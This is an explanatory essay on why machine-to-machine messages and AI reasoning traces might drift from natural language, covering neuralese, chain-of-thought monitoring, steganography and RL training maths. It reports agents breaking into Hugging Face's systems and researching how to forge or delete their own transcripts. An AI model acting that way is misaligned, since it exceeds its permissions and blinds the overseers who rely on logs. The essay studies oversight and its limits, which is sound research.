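# Why optimisation pressure could make machine-to-machine communication drift away from natural language

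## What does it mean for machine messages to drift from natural language?

Language drift occurs when an AI system's messages move away from the form or meaning of the human language it started from. This section concerns messages that machines write for machines, such as a request from one AI program to another, or working notes that a program writes and then reads back. Some researchers expect these messages to become harder for people to follow, because training and repeated use favour whatever gets results efficiently. Others think the influence of human language will prevent most of this. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about terminology, since people have used "drift" and "neuralese" for quite different things.

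A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. An agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a message board, so that it can carry out a task over many steps.

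Developers first train a model to predict an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by humans, and the model learns its English from this text. Two kinds of later training matter here. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example texts word for word. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) supplies no text to copy. The model attempts a maths problem, for example, and a program checks the final answer. If the answer passes, training makes everything the model wrote on the way to it slightly more likely next time. The pseudonymous 1a3orn (2025) points out in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* that this includes pointless repetition as well as useful deductions. RLVR does not penalise strange wording unless a developer adds a penalty for it.

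### Where the messages occur

Agents that share a task write to one another a great deal. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, summarised in *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026), around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Each of these was an inter-agent message, meaning one that an agent sends to another to get something done.

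A model also writes messages to itself. Current language models are transformers, a design that allows only a fixed number of successive computing steps for each token. Schulz (2025) explains in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that to reason for longer, the model has to write an intermediate result as tokens and read them back as input. The resulting text is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the working that a person jots down during a hard calculation. Because the same network writes and reads the trace, a private convention should develop more easily there than between two different models, which would both have to learn it.

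Developers can log both kinds of message, and people or other models read the logs to find out what a system did and why. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn (*Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, 2026) that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what happened in the Hugging Face incident. Developers can also use the logs preventively. Hashim notes that in 2025 OpenAI credited reading chains of thought with catching misbehaviour in a model still in training.

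A reasoning trace is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. Schulz reviews evidence that considerations absent from the trace can determine the answer, and that some traces are rationalisations after the fact. Schulz argues that this matters less for tasks too hard to do without writing, because the necessary steps have to pass through the text. That seems right, but it helps only a reader who can follow the text, so the value of the trace depends on how far its language has drifted from natural language.

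### The forms of departure

Compression leaves out whatever the intended reader doesn't need. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reproduces a trace about a card puzzle that contains the string "8♥→CELL-✗-FULL", presumably short for "the eight of hearts cannot go to the cell, because the cell is full". The German curse "verdammt" appears a little later, a small case of language mixing. Someone who could see the puzzle could probably work most of this out. One contributor to *The unintelligibility is ours* has a similar impression of traces from OpenAI's o3 model before its safety training, and compares them to private notes on a phone, written in a shorthand that developed over time rather than in a new alien language.

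Jargon adds new names to a language. In one of the simulated towns that Baronchelli describes, the agents used "clean null" for a claim that had been soundly tested and turned out to have no effect behind it. One of them later added CLEAN_NULL to a grading tool as a possible result, and from then on nobody could interpret that result without knowing which tests the tool accepted as sound.

In meaning shift, agents keep using ordinary words but give them new meanings. Baronchelli and colleagues had groups of ten agents play a guessing game about six indistinguishable objects. Agents running on Qwen, a Chinese model family, labelled the objects with words such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group chose matching words for an object in 63% of cases over the last 20 rounds, compared with 16% for agents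 from different groups, even after the researchers had matched up the objects to make agreement as high as possible. A word like "red" therefore had a definite meaning only within a group. A looser example from 1a3orn is o3's use of "watchers" for people who might be reading its trace, which 1a3orn takes as a possible first step towards a new language. Commenters on the post thought it was ordinary English, and it is hard to tell from a single passage who is right.

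An invented code doesn't use natural-language words either. For example, two agents might come to use "ka-3" to mean "the third door is locked". Schulz compares reading such text to meeting an unknown language, where the reader can recognise characters and perhaps word-like units but has no way to work out what they mean. Agents can also exchange numerical states instead of text. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) describes two simulated cars that must cross the same intersection without seeing each other, and that avoid a collision by exchanging lists of numbers.

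What can "meaning" amount to for a list of numbers? Andreas and colleagues identify it with the belief that a message produces in its listener. Suppose the speaker's situation is x_a, the listener already observes x_b, and the message is z. The meaning of z in that context is the probability distribution

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b),

that is, how likely each possible situation of the speaker is, given the message and what the listener can see. Two messages mean the same if they produce the same belief in every context where they occur. Andreas and colleagues measure the gap between two beliefs by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical. They wanted a way to translate between numbers and English, but the definition suits drift just as well: a word has shifted when it produces one belief in the agents and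 another in a person reading the log.

It also explains why success at a task is poor evidence that an outsider has understood the messages. In its example, one language has a name for every shape and another can only distinguish "few" sides from "many". The listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "few" makes the listener pull the right lever but leaves the listener with a false belief about the shape.

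Some strange text has no meaning. 1a3orn quotes a repetitive o3 trace that includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions", and suggests that such strings may be spandrels, evolutionary biology's term for by-products that serve no function. A spandrel would arise if a successful attempt happened to contain a stumble alongside good reasoning and training rewarded both. Deleting spandrels should have little or no effect on performance, whereas deleting the words of a working code should damage it badly. Both kinds of text have drifted from English, but spandrels don't form a new language that anyone could learn.

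### Drift and concealment

Arike and co-authors drew up the taxonomy in *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* (large language models) because they had noticed researchers talking past one another. "Neuralese" is reasoning of any length that runs through a model's internal numbers, with each round's output fed back in as input to the next. "Hidden parallelized reasoning" covers important steps that a model computes internally and in parallel, without showing them in the trace. "Encoded reasoning" stays in the text, but in a form that a monitor cannot decode or does not notice. Linguistic drift is unfamiliar language, and its subtypes are compression, language mixing, alien language and jargon. Steganography is text that looks normal but carries a second, hidden message. The taxonomy also includes "dazzling", in which a model's text persuades the monitor that bad behaviour is harmless.

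Schulz reworks the part about encoded reasoning, keeping drift and steganography and adding alien reasoning, an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In alien reasoning, the words may all be familiar but the concepts are hard to understand, as when a layperson reads a proof in abstract mathematics. This is a useful addition because a dictionary would not help such a reader. Schulz believes the three forms cover every case, but meaning shift fits them awkwardly. It does not look like an unknown language, it hides no second message, and the ideas behind it can be commonplace. Schulz classes o3's non-standard use of existing terms as drift, which is probably the best place for it.

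Drift, unlike concealment, needs no purpose and no one to hide from. Schulz therefore lists intentional encoding as a separate cause, and in October 2025 knew of no model that had encoded its reasoning without being told to. 1a3orn reasons that if odd words served to hide thoughts from overseers, they should be more common in tasks where an overseer is most likely to be reading. In o3's traces, the word "marinade" appears 8,344 times as often as in normal human text when the task is a set of dull science puzzles, and 6,943 times as often when the task concerns AI alignment. This is only one word in one model, but concealment would predict the opposite difference. Agents do sometimes try to hide what they have done. According to a Microsoft report that Baronchelli discusses, those in the Hugging Face incident looked into how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts. But a forged transcript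 can be in flawless English, so forgery is a separate problem from drift.

### The word "neuralese"

Andreas and colleagues coined the term in 2017, when they wrote of "an artificial language we might call 'neuralese'", meaning the lists of numbers that cooperating networks learned to pass to one another. Some work still uses the term in this sense, such as UniReps' *Neural Babel*, an attempt to translate the signals of networks that had learned to solve a task together.

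*AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario published in 2025, applied the word to a single model's reasoning instead of messages between agents. In the scenario, "neuralese recurrence and memory" lets a model think for longer without writing anything down. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes a passage comparing today's models to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep writing thoughts down. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, uses the word in much the same way, for a long stream of numbers that replaces written reasoning.

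Linch wrote in September 2026, just after a press report that OpenAI's Astra model reuses some of its layers in a loop and so does more of its computing between written tokens. Hashim, explaining the same news, defined neuralese more broadly, as reasoning in any form that humans cannot reliably understand. OpenAI denied that Astra was a neuralese model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim infers from this that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning.

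By December 2026 the term "neuralese" had broadened further. Microsoft's report applied it to reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or unintelligible to them, and Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, described agents talking to each other in a "unique language". This broad usage makes it easy to mistake evidence of clipped English for evidence of numerical messaging. Arike and co-authors had already asked people to stop calling linguistic drift neuralese. The distinction matters in practice because compression and shifts in meaning can arise without anyone building anything, whereas a model that can emit only tokens cannot start exchanging numerical messages, however long it trains, until an engineer builds a channel for them.

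### The argument for drift

Warnings about drift often leave out the reasoning. Techedt's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping*, for instance, reports a concern that communication between agents may gradually diverge from language that people easily understand. The full argument is roughly as follows.

1. Reward falls on results. Training and repeated use favour the messages that led to success, however they read.
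2. Messages cost something, in computing, time and money.
3. Some code that people cannot readily follow does the job better than human language, or does it as well for less.
4. Training or use can find such a code, starting from the human language that the system already has.
5. Nothing holds the messages to human language strongly enough to cancel the advantage.
6. Therefore the messages will drift away from human language.

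The cost in premise 2 is real enough. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* points to "glue tokens" such as "the" and "is", which a model must write between the tokens that make progress. Schulz adds that test scores rise with the length of the trace, so length becomes a serious expense and developers have a strong incentive to penalise it.

Premise 3 matters more than one might expect. Another contributor to *The unintelligibility is ours* accepts that o3 can learn to reason in an inhuman way, but argues that company budgets and well-run training will both discourage this as long as it is less efficient than English. If that is right, the pressure for results and economy favours English until training can reach a better code. Such a code may exist but be unreachable, so Premise 4 requires a path to it whose intermediate stages are not so inefficient that training reverts to English.

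The forms of drift do not all depend on the same premises. Using "red" in a private sense saves no tokens over using it in the usual one, so optimisation would favour a shift in meaning only if it improved precision or coordination. 1a3orn also describes a natural drift that doesn't require the new code to be better. The language of people isolated on an island for four centuries will probably change, but it need not become better suited to the island. This kind of drift requires only that reward doesn't depend on wording and that nothing else keeps the wording fixed. If all drift were of this kind, forcing a model back to ordinary language should not reduce its performance. As far as 1a3orn knows, it does, which suggests that chance is not the whole explanation.

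There are two reasons to doubt premise 5. First, a model trained on human text starts with a language that already has many fine distinctions, and developers commonly penalise it during reinforcement learning for moving far from the reference model (the model before that training began). Second, most systems must eventually produce output that a person, another model or ordinary software can use, and none of these has learned the private code.

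## When does a private code beat English?

The argument for drift requires that a code can beat human language. Whether it can depends on what the agents have to tell each other, how often, and how long they work together. Information theory gives the shortest possible length for a message, and over decades of studies psychologists have watched pairs of people shorten their messages towards that limit.

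### The shortest possible message

Suppose one agent has to tell another which of eight objects to fetch. Each object is small or large, red or blue, and a circle or a square. Three yes-or-no answers identify the object, so the message takes three binary digits, or bits. If all eight objects are equally likely, no binary code that tells them apart has a shorter average length.

The average can fall if some objects come up more often than others. The entropy of a source of messages is

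H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th message. Claude Shannon's source-coding theorem sets a floor: any code that the receiver can decode without error uses at least H bits per message on average. Suppose the agent needs the small red circle half the time and the other objects less often, as follows.

| Object | Probability | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
| Small red circle | 1/2 | 0 |
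| Large red circle | 1/4 | 10 |
| Small blue circle | 1/8 | 110 |
| Small red square | 1/16 | 1110 |
| Each of the other four | 1/64 | 111100, 111101, 111110, 111111 |

The entropy is 1/2 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 1/4 + 3/8 = 2 bits, which is exactly the average codeword length of the code in the table. No codeword is the start of another, so the receiver can always tell where each one ends.

The most common request in English is "the small red circle". "The" carries no information here, and each of the other words decides between two options. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, describe an older theory that speakers choose a description just sufficient to pick out the target, such as "the small circle" when "the circle" would fit more than one thing. With all eight objects on the table, an English speaker has to give size, colour and shape. A single symbol would identify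 the object just as well if both agents knew what it stood for.

For language models, message length is counted in tokens. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so one token can name any of the eight objects, common or rare. This shortens each message by about three tokens, however often each object comes up. In principle, one token could also stand for a whole list of objects. There are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible lists of five objects, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could give each list its own token, but both agents would have to learn all 32,768 entries.

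A code designed for one task can work badly for the next. If all eight objects became equally likely, the code in the table would average 4.25 bits, which is worse than the plain three-bit code. The extra 1.25 bits equal the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the ones the code was designed for.

### The price of agreeing a code

Suppose it takes 40 tokens to explain a codebook and each coded message then saves 3. After 13 messages the agents have saved 39 tokens, one fewer than the explanation used. The code produces a net saving from the 14th message. In general, a codebook that takes C tokens to explain and saves s tokens per message produces a net saving once the number of messages exceeds C/s.

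Misreadings delay the break-even point. If one coded message in twenty goes wrong and each mistake takes 20 tokens to repair, the average saving drops from 3 tokens to 2, and the code produces a net saving only from the 21st message. At three mistakes in twenty, repairs use up the whole saving, so the code never breaks even. Twenty tokens is also a low estimate of the harm, since a misreading could lead an agent to delete the wrong file.

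Shorthand should appear when agents repeat the same task with the same partners, and the subject is narrow enough for a small codebook to cover. Two agents that meet only once will probably stick to English. Training makes shorthand more worthwhile, because models that have already learned a convention don't need it explained at the start of each task, and a small saving can then add up over millions of runs.

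The calculation assumes that the agents agree on the codebook in advance. People rarely do this. They begin with a full description and shorten it as they go, so the early messages convey the content and establish the code at the same time.

### How pairs of people shorten

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, sat pairs of students on either side of a screen with the same 12 abstract figures. One student, the director, described the figures so that the other could put them in the right order. Each of the eight pairs did this six times. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. One director first described a figure as a person "who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended up calling it "the ice skater". The pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

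Descriptions may have shortened partly because a director with only two figures left to place needs fewer words to tell them apart. In the first round, descriptions got 4.6 words shorter with each position filled, but by the sixth round the drop was only 0.4 words. By then the pairs were relying on names they had already accepted, and the number of figures left hardly mattered. Fatigue alone doesn't explain the shortening either. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), five figures came up in every round and five others only once, and descriptions shortened selectively for the figures the pair had already discussed.

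Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, repeated the experiment over text chat with 83 pairs. Between the first round and the last, directors cut 91% of determiners such as "the" and 59% of nouns. They were mostly dropping whole pieces of information that their partners no longer needed, along with the grammatical words attached to them. The words that disappeared together tended to belong to the same phrase, more so than if directors had been removing small grammatical words one by one.

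Different pairs settled on different names for the same figure, and each pair then kept to its own. Directors also shortened a description more after their partner had chosen correctly than after a mistake. Shortening in response to evidence of being understood is an easy way to limit misreadings.

Directors who had developed a shorthand with one partner used more words when they switched to another. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), directors completed six rounds with one partner and then started again with a second. When the second partner knew nothing of the earlier conversation, directors went from 8.24 words per figure back up to 30.43. When the second partner had sat beside the director throughout, the count rose only from 8.81 to 15.42. The increase was largest, from 9.76 to 45.51, when the second partner had heard every word without seeing the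 figures. Somebody who reads a log of agents' messages without access to the files they were discussing is in much the same position as that partner. These counts partly reflect what directors expected a new partner to need, so they don't directly measure how much an overhearer understood.

### What redundancy buys

English is redundant. It uses more symbols than it needs, and a reader can guess many of them from the rest. This helps newcomers and anyone who receives a damaged message. A person who reads "the smal blue circle" corrects it without thinking. But if someone using the two-bit code sends 110 for the small blue circle and the middle digit arrives wrong, the receiver gets 100, reads it as 10 followed by 0, and fetches two red circles. Because 100 is also a valid message, the receiver can't detect the mistake.

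Engineers can add redundancy back to a code. Eight equally likely objects need three binary digits each, and a fourth digit that always makes the number of 1s even will expose any single-digit error. Software seldom corrupts the text between two agents, but the agents themselves make mistakes in writing and reading. If one writes "ka-5" instead of "ka-3", its partner goes to the wrong door. A full sentence about the door would be more likely to include a detail that conflicts with the wrong label.

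People can also use English to discuss topics that nobody planned for. If a green triangle were added to the eight objects, an English speaker could ask for it at once. The code in the table has no unused string for it, because the existing codewords already take up every possible sequence of digits. To make room, the agents would have to lengthen an existing codeword and tell each other about the change.

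### Precision

Precision, by contrast, often favours longer messages. "Restart the server if it is slow" leaves the receiver to decide what counts as slow. "Restart it if the median response takes more than 400 milliseconds" is longer but more precise. "Delete the old logs and reports" is ambiguous because "old" may or may not apply to the reports, and a pair of brackets would settle it. English also lacks names for some new concepts, and the simulated town's "clean null" filled one such gap.

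English can express a new concept exactly if the writer takes enough trouble, so a new term mostly saves repeating the definition. If the definition takes 25 tokens and the name takes 2, the name saves tokens by the second use. Jargon for new concepts should therefore appear much sooner than abbreviations for ordinary phrases, which save little per message.

Precision doesn't require privacy, either. Mathematics and programming languages are precise, and plenty of people can read them, so agents that need exactness can often borrow a public notation. The worrying case is the cheapest one, in which two agents go on writing "slow" and come to use it for "over 400 milliseconds". This shift in meaning costs no extra tokens and removes the vagueness, but a person reading the log would have no reason to suspect it. (Lists of numbers could carry finer gradations still, if the agents had a channel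 for them.)

### Short words for common things

Natural languages show traces of the same economy. In 1935 the linguist George Kingsley Zipf observed that more frequent words tend to be shorter, a pattern now called the law of abbreviation. "Fridge" is a familiar example of a common word that has been shortened. *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length* reports that the pattern held in all 986 languages in which researchers had tested it, from 80 families. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023) also found it in speech in 46 languages, measuring word length by duration.

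Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues (2022), in *The optimality of word lengths*, asked how close languages come to the best possible arrangement. Their score is

Ψ = (L_r − L) / (L_r − L_min),

where L is the average length of the words people actually use, L_r is what the average would be if existing lengths were dealt out to words at random, and L_min is what it would be if the commonest word had the shortest length, and so on down. For the codewords in the eight-object example, L_r is 4.25 and L_min is 2. Real languages score 62% or 67% on average in written characters, depending on the texts, and 65% in spoken duration. An older measure, which compares them with the shortest code that coding theory allows, gives only 30% or 40%. There is room for a shorter vocabulary than any human language has, though neither measure takes account of the other uses of length, such as making words easier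 to tell apart.

Random typing that includes spaces would also produce short common "words" and long rare ones, so the law doesn't prove that speakers are saving effort. Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017) therefore tested that explanation directly in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*. They taught 124 people the names of two alien plants, one of which appeared three times as often as the other. Each plant had its own long name, "zopekil" or "zopudon", and both shared the short name "zop". In the main condition, participants sent names to a partner at 1.2 seconds a letter, and the fastest and most accurate pair won a bonus. Since "zop" could mean either plant, the efficient solution was to use it only for the common one. People did this only when both speed and accuracy counted.

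A code must also be learnable. The eight objects could have eight unrelated labels, or they could share six words, two each for size, colour and shape. With ten values for each feature, 30 words could replace 1,000 labels. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, used simulations and laboratory experiments to argue that this kind of structure comes from two competing pressures. Learning favours a language with a compact description, which could be as simple as a single word for everything, while communication favours one that can express many distinctions.

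Kirby and colleagues' account required new generations of learners. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) disputed this after closed groups of four people developed structured languages within one generation. If the result carries over to machines, a private code that covers a wide subject should have some grammar, which would make it easier for an outsider to work out than a list of arbitrary labels.

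### When length costs nothing

Communicating agents do not always become brief. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained two small neural networks that came to use long messages. The speaker network received one of 1,000 inputs, the most common of which came up 13% of the time, and sent the listener network a string of at most 30 symbols. The networks had no human language to start from. Training rewarded the pair when the listener identified the input and did not penalise long messages.

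The successful pairs identified over 99% of the inputs, but they used long messages for nearly everything. The most frequent inputs got the longest messages, up to the limit of 30. This happened even with an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, where one symbol and an end marker would have been enough.

To find out why frequent inputs got long messages, Chaabouni and colleagues looked at networks before training. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages, but untrained listeners could tell trained speakers' long messages apart more easily than words from natural languages. Longer messages therefore helped the listener, and the speaker faced no penalty for sending them. When the researchers added a penalty proportional to message length, frequent inputs got short messages instead. The resulting code was still less efficient than natural language, and fewer training runs succeeded as the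 penalty rose.

These were simple recurrent networks trained from scratch, and a listener of another design might not favour long messages as they did. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, ran a similar comparison with Gemma, a modern model that handles text and images. Without further training, such models keep describing an image in full however often it reappears. The researchers had a speaker model write four descriptions at a time for a listener model, and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest one that the listener understood.

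In later games with human listeners, this speaker shortened its messages by 41% for photographs and 29% for abstract figures, and the listeners guessed right more often as the game went on. Training for success alone made messages 7% longer over the course of a game, while training for brevity alone reduced accuracy almost to chance. A speaker built on a different model, Pixtral, shortened its messages by only 13%, so the size of the effect depends on the model. But in both studies brevity appeared when there was a penalty for length, like the one developers apply when they want shorter reasoning traces.

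People could also read the shorthand in Vaduguru and colleagues' games. The speaker had practised only with another model, yet people responded faster to its clipped messages than to the full descriptions of a speaker trained only for success. However, they had followed each game from the first full description, as a partner would, rather than reading only the last round.

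## What does training reward, and does it protect grammar?

Vaduguru and colleagues chose their reward to study communication. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward right answers to maths and coding problems, and the language of the trace is a by-product. Whether rewarding answers protects grammar depends on what goes into a training update.

### One update, step by step

The training setup in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) is typical. It uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of RLVR, to train a Qwen model. For each problem, the model makes eight attempts of up to 1,536 tokens each. In the simplest kind of RLVR, an attempt scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

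The next step compares the attempts with one another. Suppose two of the eight are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. These differences are the attempts' advantages. (GRPO usually also divides them by the group's standard deviation, which changes their size but not their sign.) Training then moves the network's parameters in the direction

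Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ ln π(wᵢₜ | x, earlier tokens),

where Aᵢ is the advantage of the i-th attempt, wᵢₜ is its t-th token, x is the problem, and ∇ ln π is the direction that makes that token more probable in that place. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the two right attempts and pushes down, a third as hard, every token in the six wrong ones.

No term in this formula measures grammar. The advantage depends only on the final answer, and every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If one correct attempt is written in careful prose and another in fragments, training reinforces both equally. The same applies to messages between agents if developers train several agents together on a joint result. Some developers add a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, but this recipe sets that penalty to zero.

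Indifference to grammar is not yet a push away from it. Suppose a model uses a clipped style in a share q of its attempts and plain English in the rest. In the simplest model of this choice, the average push towards the clipped style is proportional to

q(1 − q)(s₁ − s₂),

where s₁ is the success rate of clipped attempts and s₂ that of plain ones. If the two styles succeed equally often, the push averages zero and only chance fluctuations remain, which is the natural drift that 1a3orn describes. If clipped attempts do better, the style spreads, but slowly at first. When q is one in a thousand, the push is about 250 times weaker than when q is a half. A model fresh from human text writes plain English nearly all the time, so a better code that it almost never tries has little chance to take hold. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework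 for measuring which traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and which pressures are responsible.

The size of an update also depends on how hard the problem is. Aphale and Liu show in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that if each of g attempts succeeds with probability p, the variance of the advantages is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g. With eight attempts, this is 0.22 when p is 0.5 and less than 0.01 when p is 0.01. When p is 0.01, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, which makes every advantage zero and leaves the model unchanged. Training therefore can't alter a model's language on problems that the model never solves.

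*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) puts the computing time spent on reinforcement learning at about 5% of that spent on pretraining (the initial prediction of text) for DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, and at more than 1.7 times the pretraining time for Beam, an open-weight model from October 2026. Much of the reinforcement learning time goes on generating attempts, so these figures overstate the share spent on changing the model. Still, reinforcement learning, which doesn't reward human-like text, has grown a great deal relative to pretraining, which does.

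### What a length penalty adds

Developers often do care about the length of the trace. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls length penalties a primary strategy for making reasoning more efficient. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes Beam's efficient use of tokens to such a penalty. During training, Beam first learned to solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, and only later learned to use extra tokens to get better results.

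*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, has a simple formula. A successful attempt of n tokens earns

R = 1 if n ≤ N, and R = 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N,

where N is a free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.1, for example, an attempt twice as long as the allowance loses 0.07 and one four times as long loses 0.14. Two right attempts no longer tie. The shorter one has the larger advantage, so training favours whatever made it shorter.

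This matters most for problems that the model has already mastered. If all eight attempts are right, plain RLVR gives each an advantage of zero. With a length penalty, the advantages differ only because of length, so training on these problems rewards only brevity. *FrogNano*'s recipe avoids this by discarding groups in which every attempt had the same result, so the penalty acts only alongside a signal about correctness.

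Crude length penalties can make a model less accurate, whatever they do to its grammar. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a small Llama model on a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus 0.005 per token whether or not the answer was right. After 50 steps, the average trace on a set of school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward had still risen, from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the reduction in the token penalty outweighed the loss of right answers. *HMPO* (2026) guards against this by multiplying the reward for brevity by the reward for accuracy, so that a short wrong answer gets no reward.

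A length penalty can shorten responses a lot without reducing accuracy, provided it isn't too harsh. In the harshest setting that *ExpThink* (2026) tried, responses fell from about 7,600 tokens to under 500 within 100 steps, and accuracy on competition maths fell from about 55% to below 35%. A milder setting cut responses to about 2,600 tokens, and accuracy rose above 65%. The original responses apparently contained a lot that the model didn't need.

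A penalty on tokens rewards any way of shortening the output, and dropping "the" and "is" is only one. Luc Feron and a colleague looked at others in *side effects of length penalty in rl*, where they applied a length penalty to correct answers while training a model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They gave it a text of 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked how many spelling errors there were. The original model recited the text word by word and got the count right 94% of the time. The trained model got it right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph instead. It saved tokens by using a less thorough method, which it chose at the start of its trace. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a length penalty cut the number of times a model backtracked in an answer from 19.14 to 6.39.

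Feron and a colleague saw no degenerate behaviour in their models, although they weren't measuring grammar. They also found that models trained with the length penalty were more likely to acknowledge in their traces that they had relied on a hint, so a shorter trace isn't necessarily less informative. A model with thousands of tokens of repetition can satisfy the penalty for some time by cutting that repetition before its sentences get worse.

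A penalty per token also discourages many coinages. Tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, usually give a common English word a single token, while an invented label such as "ka-3" may need several. Reinforcement learning doesn't change the tokeniser's vocabulary. Models can use fewer tokens by leaving words out or by giving an ordinary word more meaning, which suggests that compression and meaning shift are more likely than an invented code.

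### A formal definition of drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, set out to prove what the update formula suggests. They treat a model's response to a prompt x as a pair, made up of a trace z and an answer y. Let P be the probability distribution of the pairs that people would write, and π the model's own distribution. Language drift is then

LD(π) = E [ Σ P(z, y | x) ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ],

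where the sum runs over all possible pairs and E is the average over prompts. This is the expected KL divergence from human language to the model. Nobody can calculate P, so the proofs treat it as an unknown but fixed point, and they assume that people and models give every possible text at least some tiny probability.

Because of the order of the two distributions, each pair counts in proportion to how often people write it. Drift therefore rises much more when a model stops writing things that people write than when it adds things that people never write. A model that copied human writing half the time and produced gibberish the other half would have a drift of only ln 2, or 0.69, while one that wrote excellent English but never used one particular solution that people sometimes give would have infinite drift.

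### The three theorems

Sullivan and Koller's Theorem 1 is that drift has no upper limit under RLVR. They model a training run as any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls. To prove the theorem, they build a sequence by mixing the starting model with an extreme one that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Model n gives weight 1/(n + 1) to the starting model and the rest to the extreme one. The expected reward can't fall, because the extreme model always answers correctly. But every ordinary trace becomes n + 1 times rarer, which adds roughly ln(n + 1) to the drift, so the drift grows without limit as n increases.

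SFT is different because it rewards the text itself. By Theorem 2, drift under SFT always stays below some finite number. A run here is a sequence of models whose cross-entropy with the example texts never rises. Cross-entropy measures how improbable the examples are, on average, under the model. Suppose 90% of the examples are in plain English and 10% in a clipped notation, and the model starts out writing plain English 99% of the time. Its cross-entropy would exceed its starting value if the share of plain English fell below about 67%, so no run can take the share lower than that. In RLVR, the reward would be the same at 99% plain English as at 1% if both styles led to right answers equally often.

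The general proof uses the same idea. The distance between human language and the examples is fixed, and the examples keep the model within a certain distance of them. However, the theorem guarantees only that the resulting limit is finite, and it can be enormous. The limit grows with the largest ratio between how often people write a text and how often the examples contain it. If a single text is a million times more common in human writing than in the examples, that largest ratio is at least a million.

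The examples don't have to be written by humans, either. Much SFT data comes from other models, and Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that a student model can inherit behaviour from the teacher model that wrote its examples. For some traits, removing the examples for certain small sets of prompts left the trait in place, but having a different teacher answer those prompts got rid of it. They weren't studying language, but a teacher whose traces had drifted could presumably pass that on too. The examples can also come from the model itself. In Lambert's outline of how DeepSeek made R1, the company alternated SFT and reinforcement learning, and one of the SFT stages used a selection of the model's own outputs. This kind of SFT trains a model to keep using whatever language it has by then.

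Theorem 3 states that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. The proof starts from a perfect model, which always gives the right answer and so gives wrong answers a probability of zero. Because people sometimes give wrong answers, this model's drift is infinite. Mixing a little of it into the best model that a given cap allows raises the expected reward. No model within the cap has a higher expected reward than the best one, so the mixture must lie outside the cap.

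### Does permission amount to a cause?

The proof of Theorem 1 shows that a route to unlimited drift exists, but not that training would take it. The definition of a run includes no learning algorithm, and the proof goes straight from the starting model to the mixture. A real update can reinforce only what the model has sampled, and the model would hardly ever sample the trace that people would be least likely to write. Sullivan and Koller accept this. They write that RLVR "does not in itself cause language drift to occur", and that an SFT run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task. They also cite the RL's Razor hypothesis, which holds that reinforcement learning tends towards solutions close to the model it started from.

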